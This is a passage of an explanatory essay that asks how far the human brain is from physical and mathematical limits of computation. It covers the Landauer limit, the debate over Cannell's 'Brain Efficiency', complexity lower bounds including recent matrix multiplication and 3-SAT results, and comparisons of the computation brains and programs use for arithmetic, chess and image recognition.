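*GATE* also uses the brain to help estimate how much AI software could improve. One of its anchors is an earlier estimate that a person's brain performs about 10²⁴ FLOPs in the first 30 years of life, 12 orders of magnitude less than one forecast of the computation needed to train an AGI. That is about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s over 30 years, so this figure doesn't include the increase. The comparison suggests that software could improve enormously if the forecast is right, but the brain doesn't set the limit of that improvement. Epoch AI also considers past rates of software progress and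 a mathematical argument about how many parameters a network needs to fit its data, neither of which depends on the brain being efficient.

### Evidence that escapes the circle

To judge a system's efficiency, researchers need evidence of the minimum resources its task requires, and that evidence must not come from the amount the system itself uses. A proof can supply a lower limit, *L*, below which no method of a stated kind can do the task. A working program can supply an upper limit, *U*, because it shows that the amount it uses is enough. A system that uses *C* therefore uses between *C* ÷ *U* and *C* ÷ *L* times the minimum.

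Suppose the brain's method uses 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a task, someone writes a program that does the task equally well with 10¹², and a proof shows that no method can do it with fewer than 10⁹. The brain's method then uses between 1,000 and a million times the minimum. We need the program to rule out that the brain is perfectly efficient, and the proof to limit how wasteful it could be.

Lower limits on the resources a task requires should come from physics and mathematics, provided that the proof covers the right task and the right kind of machine. Any method that does the task with fewer resources can lower the upper limit, whether or not it resembles a brain or a neural network. The methods must be given the same inputs and meet the same standard, since the resources needed for half the task are a poor guide to those needed for the whole.

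Researchers can also remove parts of a system and test whether it still performs as well. If it does, the smaller system sets a new upper limit on what is necessary. The result covers only the abilities they tested, because the missing part may have served some other purpose. Finding nothing to remove is weaker evidence, because a different method might need far fewer steps. A pupil who adds the numbers from 1 to 100 one by one can't skip a single addition without getting the wrong answer, yet the formula 100 × 101 / 2 makes almost all of them unnecessary.

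## Do physics or mathematics set a minimum?

Physics sets a minimum for the energy needed to erase information, and mathematics sets minimums for the number of steps needed to solve some precisely stated problems. These minimums don't depend on how brains or computers work, so they avoid the circularity of judging one by the other. But the physical limit is so low that it rules out very little, and nobody has found a useful mathematical limit for anything as broad as thinking.

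### The least heat for erasing a bit

The physicist Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing information must release heat. The reasoning relies on entropy, which physicists calculate from the logarithm of the number of states a system could be in:

- A memory cell holding an unknown bit could be in either of two states. Once a computer resets it to 0, it can be in only one.
- The cell's entropy has therefore fallen by *k* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant.
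- Total entropy never falls, so the surroundings must gain at least as much as the cell lost.
- Adding that entropy to surroundings at temperature *T* takes at least *kT* ln 2 of heat.

The last step follows from what temperature is. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel, Spring 2020* (2020), the physicist Riedel describes temperature as the exchange rate between energy and entropy.

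The brain passes its heat to the blood and skull, which are at about 310 kelvin (37 °C). The limit there is

1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit

A brain running on 20 watts can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. Sandberg's figure of about 2 × 10²² is higher because, as Carlsmith notes, he used 1.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit, less than half the value the formula gives at body temperature.

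This number limits how many bits the brain can erase, but it doesn't show how many the brain actually erases or whether those erasures are useful. A 20-watt heater at body temperature has the same limit, even though it computes nothing. Riedel expects the brain's computation to be far below the limit, because most of what happens in a brain, such as cell maintenance, produces entropy without contributing to computation.

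Converting erasures to FLOPs requires another assumption. An ordinary 8-bit FLOP turns two 8-bit numbers into one, so it erases at least 8 bits. At that rate, 20 watts would allow at most about 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Real circuits also erase bits in intermediate steps. The most efficient digital multiplier that Carlsmith cites erases 512 bits per 8-bit multiplication, which lowers the maximum to about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. However, the brain may not do anything that resembles a FLOP.

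### Computing without erasing

In principle, a computer can avoid nearly all of these erasures. Adding 58 and 23 loses information because many other pairs of numbers also add up to 81. If the machine keeps the 58 along with the answer, it can recover the 23 and has erased nothing, which is called reversible computing. According to Riedel, a method that Charles Bennett published in 1989 can convert any ordinary computation into a reversible one that takes at most two or three times as long and uses modestly more memory.

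Reversible computers are hard to build because, besides not erasing bits, the hardware must waste almost no energy in any other way. Michael Frank, who works on reversible computing, has said that such hardware would make today's best devices look as crude as chiselled stone tablets. But such a machine is physically possible, so the Landauer limit does not strictly cap how much computing 20 watts can support.

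Most of the experts Carlsmith consulted still doubted that the brain does more than one FLOP's worth of useful work per bit it could erase. Their best evidence is how much energy the brain's parts use. The table compares the energy of several events with the Landauer limit, using Carlsmith's figures and a rate of 10¹⁴ synaptic events per second.

| Event | Energy, in multiples of the Landauer limit |
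|---|---|
| Breaking down one molecule of ATP, the cell's fuel | About 36 |
| One synaptic event, as a share of the brain's 20 watts | About 70 million |
| One FLOP on an Nvidia V100 chip | About 1 billion |
| One spike in the cortex, with all its costs | About 100 billion |

Paul Christiano was very confident that the brain needs at least ten ATP molecules to do the equivalent of a FLOP. The brain can use at most about 2 × 10²⁰ ATP molecules per second, so if he is right, 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s would be enough to match it. His argument depends on what cells can plausibly do with an ATP molecule and hardly uses the Landauer limit.

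Some biological processes get close to the Landauer limit. Carlsmith cites research finding that the machinery cells use to assemble proteins is only about ten times worse than the limit. Nobody has found similar efficiency in the way neurons signal.

### Cannell's case for a brain near its limits

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky claimed in 2021 that the brain was about six orders of magnitude from the thermodynamic limits. Jacob Cannell concluded in *Brain Efficiency* that it was within about one order of magnitude of them, given its size.

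That seems hard to reconcile with synaptic events that use 70 million times the Landauer limit. Cannell argues that the bare limit is the wrong standard, because a working computer has to be reliable and precise and has to send signals over a distance. The Landauer limit is about 0.02 electronvolts (1 eV is 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules), but a switch that used only this much energy would be wrong 49% of the time. Reducing errors to 1% takes about 0.1 eV, and very reliable switching takes about 1 eV.

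He then estimates two minimums for the whole brain:

- **Synapses.** He assumes that a synapse multiplies by a weight with about 8 bits of precision, using a continuous quantity of charge instead of digits. Random variation in the charge would drown out the answer unless the synapse used about 100,000 charged particles. At roughly 0.1 eV each, all the brain's synapses together need 0.1 to 1 watt.
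- **Wiring.** He treats axons and dendrites as chains of segments about a nanometre long, each of which must spend the energy of one reliable bit to pass a bit along. That comes to 10 to 100 femtojoules per bit per millimetre (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules), or about 0.1 to 1 watt for all the brain's wiring.

Together these make 0.2 to 2 watts, compared with the 10 watts that Cannell thinks the brain uses.

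He also argues that cooling limits how small a brain can be. He calculates that without active cooling, the brain's heat output would be enough to boil the blood, and a brain a tenth as wide with the same power would reach about 1,180 kelvin. However, his formula applies to an object that loses heat only by radiation, whereas blood cools a brain and moving air or liquid cools a chip. The calculation therefore shows why cooling matters, but not how small a computer could be.

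The estimate for synapses depends heavily on the assumed precision. Cannell reasons that each extra bit of precision takes about four times as many charged particles. He assumes 8 bits, partly because artificial networks seem to need 5 to 8 bits per parameter to learn well. He also cites measurements of about 5 bits for real synapses, which would lower the minimum by a factor of about 64. So this minimum depends partly on an assumption about what synapses have to compute, which can't be derived from physics.

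### Do wires have a minimum?

The commenter DaemonicSigil replied in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* that none of Cannell's additions to the Landauer limit are laws of physics. A reliable bit needs a high energy barrier, but a machine can recover most of that energy when it erases the bit. Multiplication doesn't have to use a continuous quantity of charge. DaemonicSigil put Cannell's figure for one 8-bit multiplication at about 6,000 eV, but at the Landauer limit, erasing the two 8-bit inputs requires at most 0.32 eV. Even the 512 erasures in Carlsmith's digital multiplier would require only about 10 eV at that limit.

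Moving a bit requires no minimum amount of energy. DaemonicSigil's example is a hard drive drifting through space, which can carry its data any distance without using energy. Cannell had acknowledged that light and superconductors can carry signals with very little loss, but thought both impractical for the short connections inside a chip. DaemonicSigil considered this impracticality a claim about engineering, which future inventors might overturn.

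Cannell answered that he had meant only conventional, irreversible computers, which do lose all the energy of each bit. He counts the brain among them. He agreed that he should be more careful to say "limits for conventional computation".

Steven Byrnes objected that Cannell's picture of wires was wrong even for conventional computers. In standard electronics, a wire's behaviour depends on its resistance, capacitance and inductance per unit of length, and the wire has no nanometre segments that copy a bit from one to the next. Suppose the voltage at one end of a 0.1-millimetre wire rises over 0.1 nanoseconds. A signal crosses the wire much faster than that, so the voltage rises almost simultaneously along its whole length. No part of the wire holds a different bit from the rest, so no bits need to be erased.

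Another commenter, spxtr, tested Cannell's minimum on a real product, a 100-metre coaxial cable. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* reproduces the calculation:

1. Put 1 watt of signal into the cable at a frequency of 5 gigahertz. According to spxtr, about 0.906 watts turn into heat on the way.
2. A standard theorem gives the most information a channel can carry for a given bandwidth, signal and noise. With ordinary thermal noise, this cable could carry about 160 billion bits per second.
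3. Dividing the heat by the bits and then by the 100,000 millimetres of cable gives about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre.

Cannell's lowest figure was 10, more than 150 times higher. The theorem gives the maximum rate the cable could carry, which no one has achieved, and the cable is far too thick to connect neurons or transistors. But if a minimum per millimetre followed from thermodynamics, it would apply to thick cables too. Real chips use 10 to 100 femtojoules, which spxtr attributed to engineering constraints.

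These exchanges were part of a 2023 contest for the best technical contributions to the debate about Cannell's essay. The contest attracted more than 100 comments. DaemonicSigil, spxtr, Byrnes and Ege Erdil each won $150, and Cannell paid some of the prize money. The organiser, a self-described layman, judged entries on whether they added something new and substantial, so the prizes don't show who was right. However, he said he had moved from being very sympathetic to Cannell's view to being much more sceptical. He thought the model of wires as chains of tiny segments was probably invalid, but still found many of Cannell's points about design trade-offs sensible.

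The critics were right that thermodynamics doesn't put the brain near a limit. Cannell may still be right that it would be hard to build a much more energy-efficient machine from slow, densely packed, irreversible parts that do what he thinks synapses do. Even if he is, this would limit only the energy per operation, not the number of operations.

### What the brain spends its energy on

Measurements of neurons also suggest that the brain is far from the thermodynamic limit. Carlsmith cites a 1998 study by Simon Laughlin and colleagues, which found that synapses and cells use 10⁵ to 10⁸ times the thermodynamic minimum per bit. Riedel gives the example of the nerves that signal your leg to kick, which use far more energy than the Landauer limit requires for the few bits that specify the movement. He thinks this is partly because a nerve is large and has many moving parts, so it needs some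 redundancy.

The brain spends much of its energy on "housekeeping", such as making proteins and fats, rather than on signalling. Rough estimates put the housekeeping share at about 40% for the whole brain and 25% for the grey matter of the cortex.

Researchers have revised how they divide the rest. David Attwell and Simon Laughlin's 2001 energy budget for rodents attributed nearly half of signalling energy to spikes. It assumed that a spike used four times the theoretical minimum, based on a 1952 model of squid nerves. When researchers measured rat nerve fibres in 2009, they found that the inward and outward flows of ions overlapped much less than in squid, so less charge had to be pumped back afterwards. Scientific American's *Earlier Model of Human Brain's Energy Usage Underestimated Its Efficiency* reports that these spikes were about three times more efficient than the squid model implied.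 The team now attributed about 15% of signalling energy to spikes and 85% to synapses. They tested only fibres in the hippocampus, and other parts of the brain may differ.

If the old assumption was four times the minimum, a threefold improvement puts a rat's spike only about a third above the minimum, which is the least charge that can change the voltage of that particular fibre. A spike in the cortex uses around 100 billion times the Landauer limit, which is the least heat for erasing one bit by any means. Evolution seems to have made sending spikes down axons very energy-efficient, but this doesn't show that spikes and axons are an energy-efficient way to send information.

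The share of the brain's energy that goes to computing depends on what counts as computing. William Levy and Victoria Calvert (2021), in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*, counted both spikes and the release of neurotransmitter as communication. On that definition, they estimated that the cortex uses about 0.1 watts for computation and 3.5 watts for communication. Counting everything at the synapse as computation would give computation a much larger share for the same cell activity.

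Computers also use energy to move data. *Brain Efficiency* estimates that a GPU simulating a brain-sized network would have to read about 10¹⁵ bits of weights at every step from memory chips about 3 centimetres away. At 100 steps per second, that alone would take 300 kilowatts. The brain keeps each weight at its synapse and sends only the neurons' signals over long distances, which Cannell estimates is about 10,000 times more efficient. This is an advantage over a GPU that processes one input at a time, though batching reduces it.

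### Proving that a problem is hard

In mathematics, any working method sets an upper bound on the number of steps a problem needs. A lower bound is much harder to prove, because it has to hold for every possible method.

Mathematics sets a minimum for sorting, for example. Three cards can be in six orders. Each comparison of two cards has two outcomes, so two comparisons can distinguish only four orders. No method can therefore always sort three cards with fewer than three comparisons. The same argument shows that sorting a million cards takes at least about 18 million comparisons. Comparing every card with every other would take 500 billion, but good sorting methods need only about 20 million.

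Even this proof covers only methods that compare cards with each other. If the cards are numbered from one to a million, a program can put each card into the slot with its number without comparing any cards. A lower bound always depends on the kind of machine and the steps it is allowed to take.

Nobody has proved a lower bound like this for cognition, mainly because cognition isn't a precisely stated problem. A proof would need an exact description of every input and of what counts as a good enough answer. Mathematicians also tend to prove bounds for the worst possible inputs, whereas a brain needs to handle only the situations it is likely to meet. Even then, a rough answer is often enough.

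### Matrix multiplication

Lower bounds are rare even for precisely defined problems. Matrix multiplication, one of the most important calculations in AI, combines two square tables of *n* rows and *n* columns into a third. The ordinary method uses *n* multiplications for each of the *n*² entries in the answer, or *n*³ in total.

Quanta Magazine's *Mathematicians Inch Closer to Matrix Multiplication Goal* (2021) recounts that in 1969 Volker Strassen reportedly set out to prove that multiplying two-by-two matrices takes eight multiplications, but found a way to do it with seven. A program can treat a large matrix as a two-by-two matrix of smaller blocks and apply his method repeatedly. Doubling the matrix's width *n* then multiplies the work by seven instead of eight, so the total grows as about *n*^2.81.

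Other researchers gradually lowered the exponent to 2.371339, the record that Alman and Li (2026) give. The only known lower bound was 2, because a program has to read and write about *n*² numbers. Many researchers expected the true exponent to be 2.

In October 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated method with an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25. The computer scientist Amir Shpilka soon explained it and gave an explicit algorithm in *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (2026). *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes the 111-page paper that OpenAI released on 24 November, which proves that no method can have a lower exponent. OpenAI formalised the exponent in Lean, a program that checks proofs. The table shows how much the exponent matters for matrices with 10,000 rows and columns.

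| Method or limit | Exponent | *n* to that power, for *n* = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary method | 3 | 10¹² |
| Strassen (1969) | 2.81 | 1.7 × 10¹¹ |
| Record before October 2026 | 2.371339 | 3 × 10⁹ |
| Proved minimum | 2.25 | 10⁹ |
| Reading and writing the numbers | 2 | 10⁸ |

The exponent gives only the rate of growth, so the last column isn't a count of operations. Each method also has a constant multiplier, and a lower exponent often comes with a much larger constant. If the new method's constant were a million times the ordinary method's, the new method would save work only once *n*^0.75 passed a million, at *n* = 100 million. A matrix of that size has 10¹⁶ entries, which at one byte each would fill the main memory of 125,000 H100 chips.

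Whether the new method is useful in practice therefore depends on its constant and on how much data it has to move. The precedents aren't encouraging. Strassen's method sometimes helps with large matrices, but the later record-setting methods had such large constants that programmers didn't use them.

### One input at a time

Even a practical version would save a brain little computation. When one set of signals arrives at a layer of neurons, the calculation is closer to multiplying a single list of *n* numbers by an *n* × *n* table of stored weights. The ordinary method uses each of the *n*² weights once. If the weights have no pattern to exploit, each one can change the answer, so about *n*² operations is close to the minimum.

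Fast matrix multiplication saves work by sharing it between many lists of numbers. With *n* lists, the ordinary method needs *n*³ operations, or *n*² per list. A method with an exponent of 2.25 needs about *n*^1.25 per list, which for *n* = 10,000 is a thousand times fewer, ignoring the constant factor. A data centre that handles many requests at once could in principle benefit, and so could training, which processes many examples together. A brain has one stream of experience and must respond to each moment too soon to collect 10,000 of them and process them together.

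This is one of the few places where mathematics supports the view that the brain's way of calculating is hard to improve on. But *n*² is the minimum only for reproducing what a particular set of weights does. Another network might do the same task with far fewer weights. There may also be a shortcut if the original weights have a pattern. If they were all equal, for example, a program could add up the inputs once and use the sum for every neuron.

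### Hard problems that turned out to be easier

When computer scientists can't prove a lower bound, they often assume one. Three of the best-known assumptions fell in October 2026.

The first concerned 3-SAT, a logic puzzle with *n* true-or-false variables and a list of conditions. Each condition specifies values for three variables and is met if at least one variable has its specified value. The task is to determine whether any assignment of values to the *n* variables meets every condition. Trying them all takes 2ⁿ attempts, and the Exponential Time Hypothesis was that any method needs time that grows exponentially with *n*. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Lance Fortnow, October 2026) describes how OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis with a machine-checked proof and Anthropic posted its own refutation.

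In *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (October 2026), Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams refuted two more, using a proof that an Anthropic model produced. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list of *n* add up to zero, and researchers had assumed that the running time must grow essentially as *n*². The new exponent is 1.9992. For finding the shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network, the exponent fell from 3 to 2.9995.

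These improvements are far too small to matter in practice. For a list of a billion numbers, lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 saves less than 2% of the work, even if the constant factors are the same. Halving the work would require a list of about 10³⁷⁶ numbers. The 3-SAT result is a much bigger change in theory, but a number of attempts that grows more slowly than exponentially can still be impractically large. If it were 2 to the power *n*/log₂ *n*, for example, a puzzle with 1,000 variables would still take about 10³⁰ attempts.

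The refutations matter for arguments about the brain because Cannell and his critic disagreed about how much it means that neither evolution nor people have found a vastly better algorithm for intelligence. Researchers also failed for decades to beat the assumed limits for these three problems, which are far simpler and easier to state than intelligence, and the limits were wrong. Failure to find a better method is therefore weaker evidence that none exists than it may seem. But matrix multiplication turned out to be harder than many experts expected, so the evidence doesn't all point towards hidden shortcuts.

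### Trading operations for memory and time

The minimum computation for a task can depend on how much memory is available. A program can multiply two 8-bit numbers without any arithmetic by looking up the answer in a table of 65,536 entries. For 32-bit numbers, the table would need about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ entries, so calculating the answer is much better. With unlimited memory, a computer could in principle look up every answer, and the minimum number of FLOPs would be close to zero for any task with a limited number of possible inputs. A useful minimum therefore has to specify the amount of memory.

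A task can also require a minimum amount of memory. A system that must be able to recall a billion unrelated yes-or-no facts without error needs at least a billion bits of storage, whatever program it runs. We can calculate a similar minimum for any skill that depends on arbitrary facts, such as knowing people's names, but only if we know how many facts the skill requires and how far they can be compressed.

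The number of operations also depends on how many steps can happen one after another. To find a name in an alphabetical list of a million, a computer can check the middle, discard half the list and repeat, which takes about 20 comparisons in sequence. A machine with a million simple parts could compare every name at once and finish in a single step, but it would do 50,000 times as many comparisons. Byrnes's argument about slow neurons suggests that the brain may need many of its operations only because its neurons are slow.

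*Brain Efficiency* explains the brain's slowness as a trade-off between speed and memory. Cannell estimates that hardware as efficient as the brain would use 10 watts at about 1,000 cycles per second, 10 kilowatts at a million and 10 megawatts at a billion. With only 10 watts, a designer can build a fast machine with a small memory or a slow machine with a huge one, and Cannell thinks learning favours the huge memory. By his estimate, for example, a 2021 GPU could do the arithmetic for a brain-sized network at low speed but has less than a thousandth of the memory required. Holding the network would take about 1,000 GPUs, which could then run 1,000 copies of it at once.

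This is a plausible reason for an animal to have a slow brain, but it doesn't mean that a computer with plenty of power should be slow too. The memory requirement assumes that the computer has to store all of the brain's weights.

### Could a processor from 1982 be enough?

Yudkowsky has suggested that, with the right program, a processor from 1982 could run a human-level intelligence. One reply is that such a processor would be too slow even to read the signals from one eye. A typical personal-computer processor of that period, such as Intel's 80286, could carry out roughly one or two million instructions per second. The human optic nerve has about a million fibres, and people can recognise about ten images per second. Reading one value from each fibre for each image would take ten million instructions per second, several times more than the processor could manage.

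Smaller pictures don't help much. Image classifiers often use pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, or about 150,000 numbers per picture. Ten such pictures per second would take up most or all of the processor's time.

This is a real lower bound, and like the old one for matrix multiplication, it holds because a program can't use information it hasn't read. It is a strong objection if the machine has to see as well as a person does in real time, but a much weaker one if the machine works slowly, ignores most of each picture or handles only text. Someone reading a few words per second takes in only a few dozen characters per second, which even a 1982 processor could read using very little of its time. Counting inputs can't settle the remaining doubt about such a machine, which is whether so little computation and memory could support the thinking.

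The bound of ten million operations per second is also far below most estimates for the brain, and eight orders of magnitude below 10¹⁵. Nobody has proved that seeing takes more operations than reading the input, although no existing program sees as well as a person with anywhere near so few.

### Is the brain near its best at something?

Paul Christiano's argument in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Paul Christiano, Fall 2019-Spring 2020* (2020) would narrow this gap. The brain can perform an enormous range of tasks on an enormous range of inputs, and he thinks that for at least one task, on some inputs, its method probably uses a large part of the brain and comes within one or two orders of magnitude of the best possible. Any machine that matched the brain on everything would have to match it on that task too, so it would need nearly as much computation.

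He compares the brain to a 1960s computer. Much of what such a machine did was wasteful by modern standards, but some of its programs, such as those for sorting, were probably close to the best possible. The sorting example is sound, because there is a proven minimum number of comparisons that any method of sorting by comparison needs in the worst case.

His other example was the logic puzzle SAT, the general form of 3-SAT. He noted that the obvious method takes 2ⁿ steps and that computer scientists roughly agreed this was close to the best possible on the hardest inputs. The strong form of the Exponential Time Hypothesis was much the same belief, and it was disproved along with the ordinary form in October 2026. The obvious method is therefore not nearly optimal, though most experts in 2020 would have said it was.

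Christiano's conclusion could still be true, since it requires only that one suitable task exist among a vast number. But he doesn't name the task, and it might be something nobody would want a machine to do, such as reproducing a person's exact reactions to meaningless patterns. The brain could do that with close to the minimum computation and still use a million times more than necessary to translate a sentence or plan a journey.

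## What do brains and machines spend on the same task?

If a program does a task as well as a person, the computation it uses is enough for that task, whether or not it works like a brain. To compare the person with the program, we can multiply the time the person takes by 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which Carlsmith thinks is probably enough to match the whole brain. His range runs from about 100 times lower to 100 times higher, so only large differences between the person and the program are meaningful.

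### Multiplying two eight-digit numbers

Suppose a person with pencil and paper takes two minutes to multiply two eight-digit numbers, and only the exact answer counts. A language model with 100 billion active parameters gets the answer in 100 tokens. An ordinary processor needs a few instructions to fetch the inputs and store the result, but only one to multiply, because the answer has at most 16 digits and fits in a 64-bit number.

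| Method | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Person, counting the whole brain | 120 seconds × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs |
| Language model | 100 tokens × 2 × 10¹¹ FLOPs | 2 × 10¹³ FLOPs |
| Processor | One multiplication, plus fetching and storing | Fewer than 10 instructions |

The person uses 6,000 times as many operations as the language model, which uses over a trillion times as many as the processor. Nearly all of the person's and the model's operations are therefore unnecessary for this task, although the model would seem very efficient if compared only with the person.

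Changing the assumptions makes little difference. If the model needs 1,000 tokens to write out its working, it still uses 600 times fewer operations than the person. A multiply instruction involves more work than the table shows. An eight-digit number has up to 27 binary digits, so the schoolbook method needs 27 × 27 = 729 one-digit products, and adding them up might take a few thousand simple logic operations. But each of the model's FLOPs also consists of many logic operations, so the gap between the instruction and the model remains very large.

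The person's total is high because a brain that evolved for other purposes is inefficient at each step, not because the pencil-and-paper method takes too many steps. The method takes 8 × 8 = 64 products of single digits, and perhaps 200 steps in all with carrying and adding. That works out at 6 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs per step, for steps as simple as 7 × 8.

### How much of the brain should count?

The person's total includes the whole brain for two minutes, although much of the brain is busy with other things, such as seeing, hearing and staying upright. Someone choosing between a clerk and a calculator should count the whole brain, because a person doing long multiplication can't do much else that needs attention. But an estimate of how much computation the skill itself takes should count only the brain activity it uses, which is very hard to measure.

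The same problem arises with machines. A dense language model uses all its parameters for every token, including many that have nothing to do with arithmetic, while a mixture-of-experts model uses only a fraction of them. Counting the whole brain but only the active part of a network therefore favours the machine.

The result would change if multiplying took no more than a 6,000th of the person's brain activity, or about 14 million neurons' worth. The person would then use no more operations than the language model. That share might be too small, but it isn't absurd, and a lower estimate for the whole brain would make the required share larger.

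The brain uses far more operations than the processor, whatever share of its activity we count toward the task. A single cortical neuron with 7,000 synapses, firing 0.16 times a second, causes about 130,000 synaptic events in two minutes, while the processor finishes the task in fewer than ten instructions.

### Chess

Chess has an unusually clear standard of performance because players have Elo ratings based on their results. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91% against them. Grandmasters generally need a rating of 2,500, and Garry Kasparov had about 2,850 when IBM's Deep Blue beat him in 1997. A player who thinks about a move for three minutes uses 1.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs, counting the whole brain.

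*Measuring hardware overhang* (2020) tested how slow a computer could be and still play chess at Kasparov's level. In 10,000 games, Stockfish 8, a conventional program that searches through possible moves and replies, played slower versions of itself and older programs. It reached a rating of 2,850 at 68 million instructions per second, which a 1994 desktop processor could manage. At that speed, a computer executes 1.2 × 10¹⁰ instructions in three minutes. The test limited the number of positions Stockfish could examine instead of running it on an old machine, and gave it more memory than such a machine might have had.

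Neural networks can play chess well without looking ahead. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes networks that choose a move in a single pass. The smaller one has 6 million parameters and a rating of 2,105. Its reported count is 214 million operations per move, which fits the network's dimensions only if a multiplication and an addition together count as one operation. The network therefore uses about 430 million FLOPs per move.

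A small network can play much better if it looks ahead. The 6.3-million-parameter network in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) scored 1,658 without searching and about 2,900 with 1,000 searches per move. The network applies most of its parameters at each of the board's 64 squares, so one evaluation takes roughly 6.3 million × 64 × 2 ≈ 8 × 10⁸ FLOPs. A move with 1,000 searches therefore takes about 8 × 10¹¹ FLOPs.

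| Player | Rating | Operations per move | How many times more the brain uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monroe and Chalmers, small network | 2,105 | 4 × 10⁸ | 400 million |
| Monroe and Chalmers, large network | 2,347 | 2.6 × 10¹⁰ | 7 million |
| Braun, 100 searches | 2,328 to 2,456 | 8 × 10¹⁰ | 2 million |
| Braun, 1,000 searches | 2,823 to 2,925 | 8 × 10¹¹ | 200,000 |
| Stockfish 8, slowed down | 2,850 | 1.2 × 10¹⁰ | 15 million |

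The ratings come from different scales, and none is the scale used for human tournaments. Braun measured his network against a limited version of Stockfish. Monroe and Chalmers measured theirs against an earlier network, whose published rating of 2,299 they took as fixed. That earlier network comes from *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), which describes its play as "grandmaster-level" only against human opponents. A little direct evidence comes from *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), which reports that a network with as many layers as Monroe and Chalmers's larger one, playing without search, won all five games against a human rated above 2,100.

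These uncertainties are small compared with the gap in computation. Strong players can move in a few seconds, though they play less well. At three seconds a move, the brain's total falls to 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs, still almost 4,000 times what Braun's network uses for 1,000 searches.

Playing chess like a person is a different task from playing it well, and in some ways harder. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) trained a network with 79 million parameters to predict the moves people made in online games. It was right 57.1% of the time, a record, although far smaller networks can beat most of those people. No program could score 100%, because two people with the same rating often choose different moves. Even so, the result shows why the computation needed to copy a brain's decisions is a poor guide to the computation needed to make good ones.

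### Less than an insect's brain?

Paul Christiano said in 2018 that playing chess much better than a human takes "a brain very much smaller than an insect brain". In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes checked this by comparing a honey bee with a superhuman chess network like AlphaZero's. The bee has perhaps 1 million neurons and 1 billion synapses, and he guessed that the network had fewer than 50 million parameters. Braun's network has 6.3 million parameters, about one for every 160 of the bee's synapses.

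Counting parameters flatters the networks, though. A computer can use the same parameter at all 64 squares, whereas a brain would need a separate synapse for each. Byrnes makes the same point about the visual cortex, where many small patches of tissue probably each have to learn to detect edges for themselves. With a separate connection for every use, the sizes look quite different:

- AlphaZero's network would need about 1.8 billion connections, nearly twice as many as the bee has synapses.
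- Braun's would need about 400 million.
- Monroe and Chalmers's small network would need about 200 million.

Comparing operations also gives a mixed result. If a bee's neurons fire 0.1 to 1 times a second, as Carlsmith assumes for people, its brain has 10⁸ to 10⁹ synaptic events per second. At one FLOP per event, that makes 1.8 × 10¹⁰ to 1.8 × 10¹¹ FLOPs in three minutes. The slowed-down Stockfish uses slightly fewer operations than the low end of this range. Braun's network falls within the range at 100 searches, but at 1,000 searches it uses 4 to 45 times as many operations as the bee.

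So Christiano was roughly right. Champion-level chess takes about as much computation as an insect's brain performs, perhaps somewhat less, but "very much smaller" is true only of the number of stored parameters. A bee's brain, though, does many things that Stockfish can't.

### Pictures, speech and translation

Seeing is a fairer test of the brain than chess. As Carlsmith points out, evolution didn't optimise the brain for board games or for multiplying large numbers, but animals have always needed to recognise food and predators.

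Eric Drexler compared machines and brains on three such tasks in a 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford. For each task, he found a program that performed about as well as people and worked out how many FLOP/s it would need to run at human speed. He then assumed that the task takes up some share of the brain's current activity, not counting the formation of long-term memories. Dividing the program's FLOP/s by that share gives an estimate for the whole brain.

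| Task | Program's FLOP/s | Assumed share of the brain | Implied FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting ten pictures a second into 1,000 categories | 10¹⁰ | 0.1% | 10¹³ |
| Transcribing English or Mandarin speech | 10⁹ | 0.1% | 10¹² |
| Translating one sentence a second | 10¹¹ | 1% | 10¹³ |

The shares are guesses. For labelling pictures, Drexler started from the visual cortex, which makes up more than 10% of the brain, and supposed that the program's job would need 1% of the whole brain. He argues that even very different guesses would leave the brain below 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. For the brain to reach that figure, labelling pictures would have to take up only a 100,000th of its activity, or about 860,000 neurons' worth, and transcribing speech only a millionth, or 86,000 neurons' worth. Drexler finds such small shares implausible, given how much of the brain deals with sight and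 sound.

That is persuasive only if the programs do a recognisable part of the brain's job. Carlsmith asks what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates, and doubts that "surely at least a millionth" is a sensible answer. Even the first visual area of the cortex does more than analyse pictures. In mice, its activity also reflects the animal's movement. In one study of 307 neurons from this area in monkeys, the picture shown explained more than 15% of the variation in firing for only about half of the neurons.

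It is also uncertain what level of performance counts as equal to a person's. EfficientNet-B2, an image classifier that uses 10⁹ FLOPs per picture, includes the right label among its top five guesses 95% of the time. According to *Brain Efficiency*, people can match that with training but manage only about 75% without it, partly because many of the categories are obscure. Classifiers do worse on unfamiliar kinds of pictures. On one set of pictures of everyday objects, chosen to be harder, the accuracy of several networks fell by 40 to 45 percentage points, though later networks recovered much of the loss. People can probably also recognise more than 10,000 categories, compared with the classifier's 1,000. In a test that showed pictures for a fifth of a second, however, networks beat people by more than five percentage points unless the pictures were distorted.

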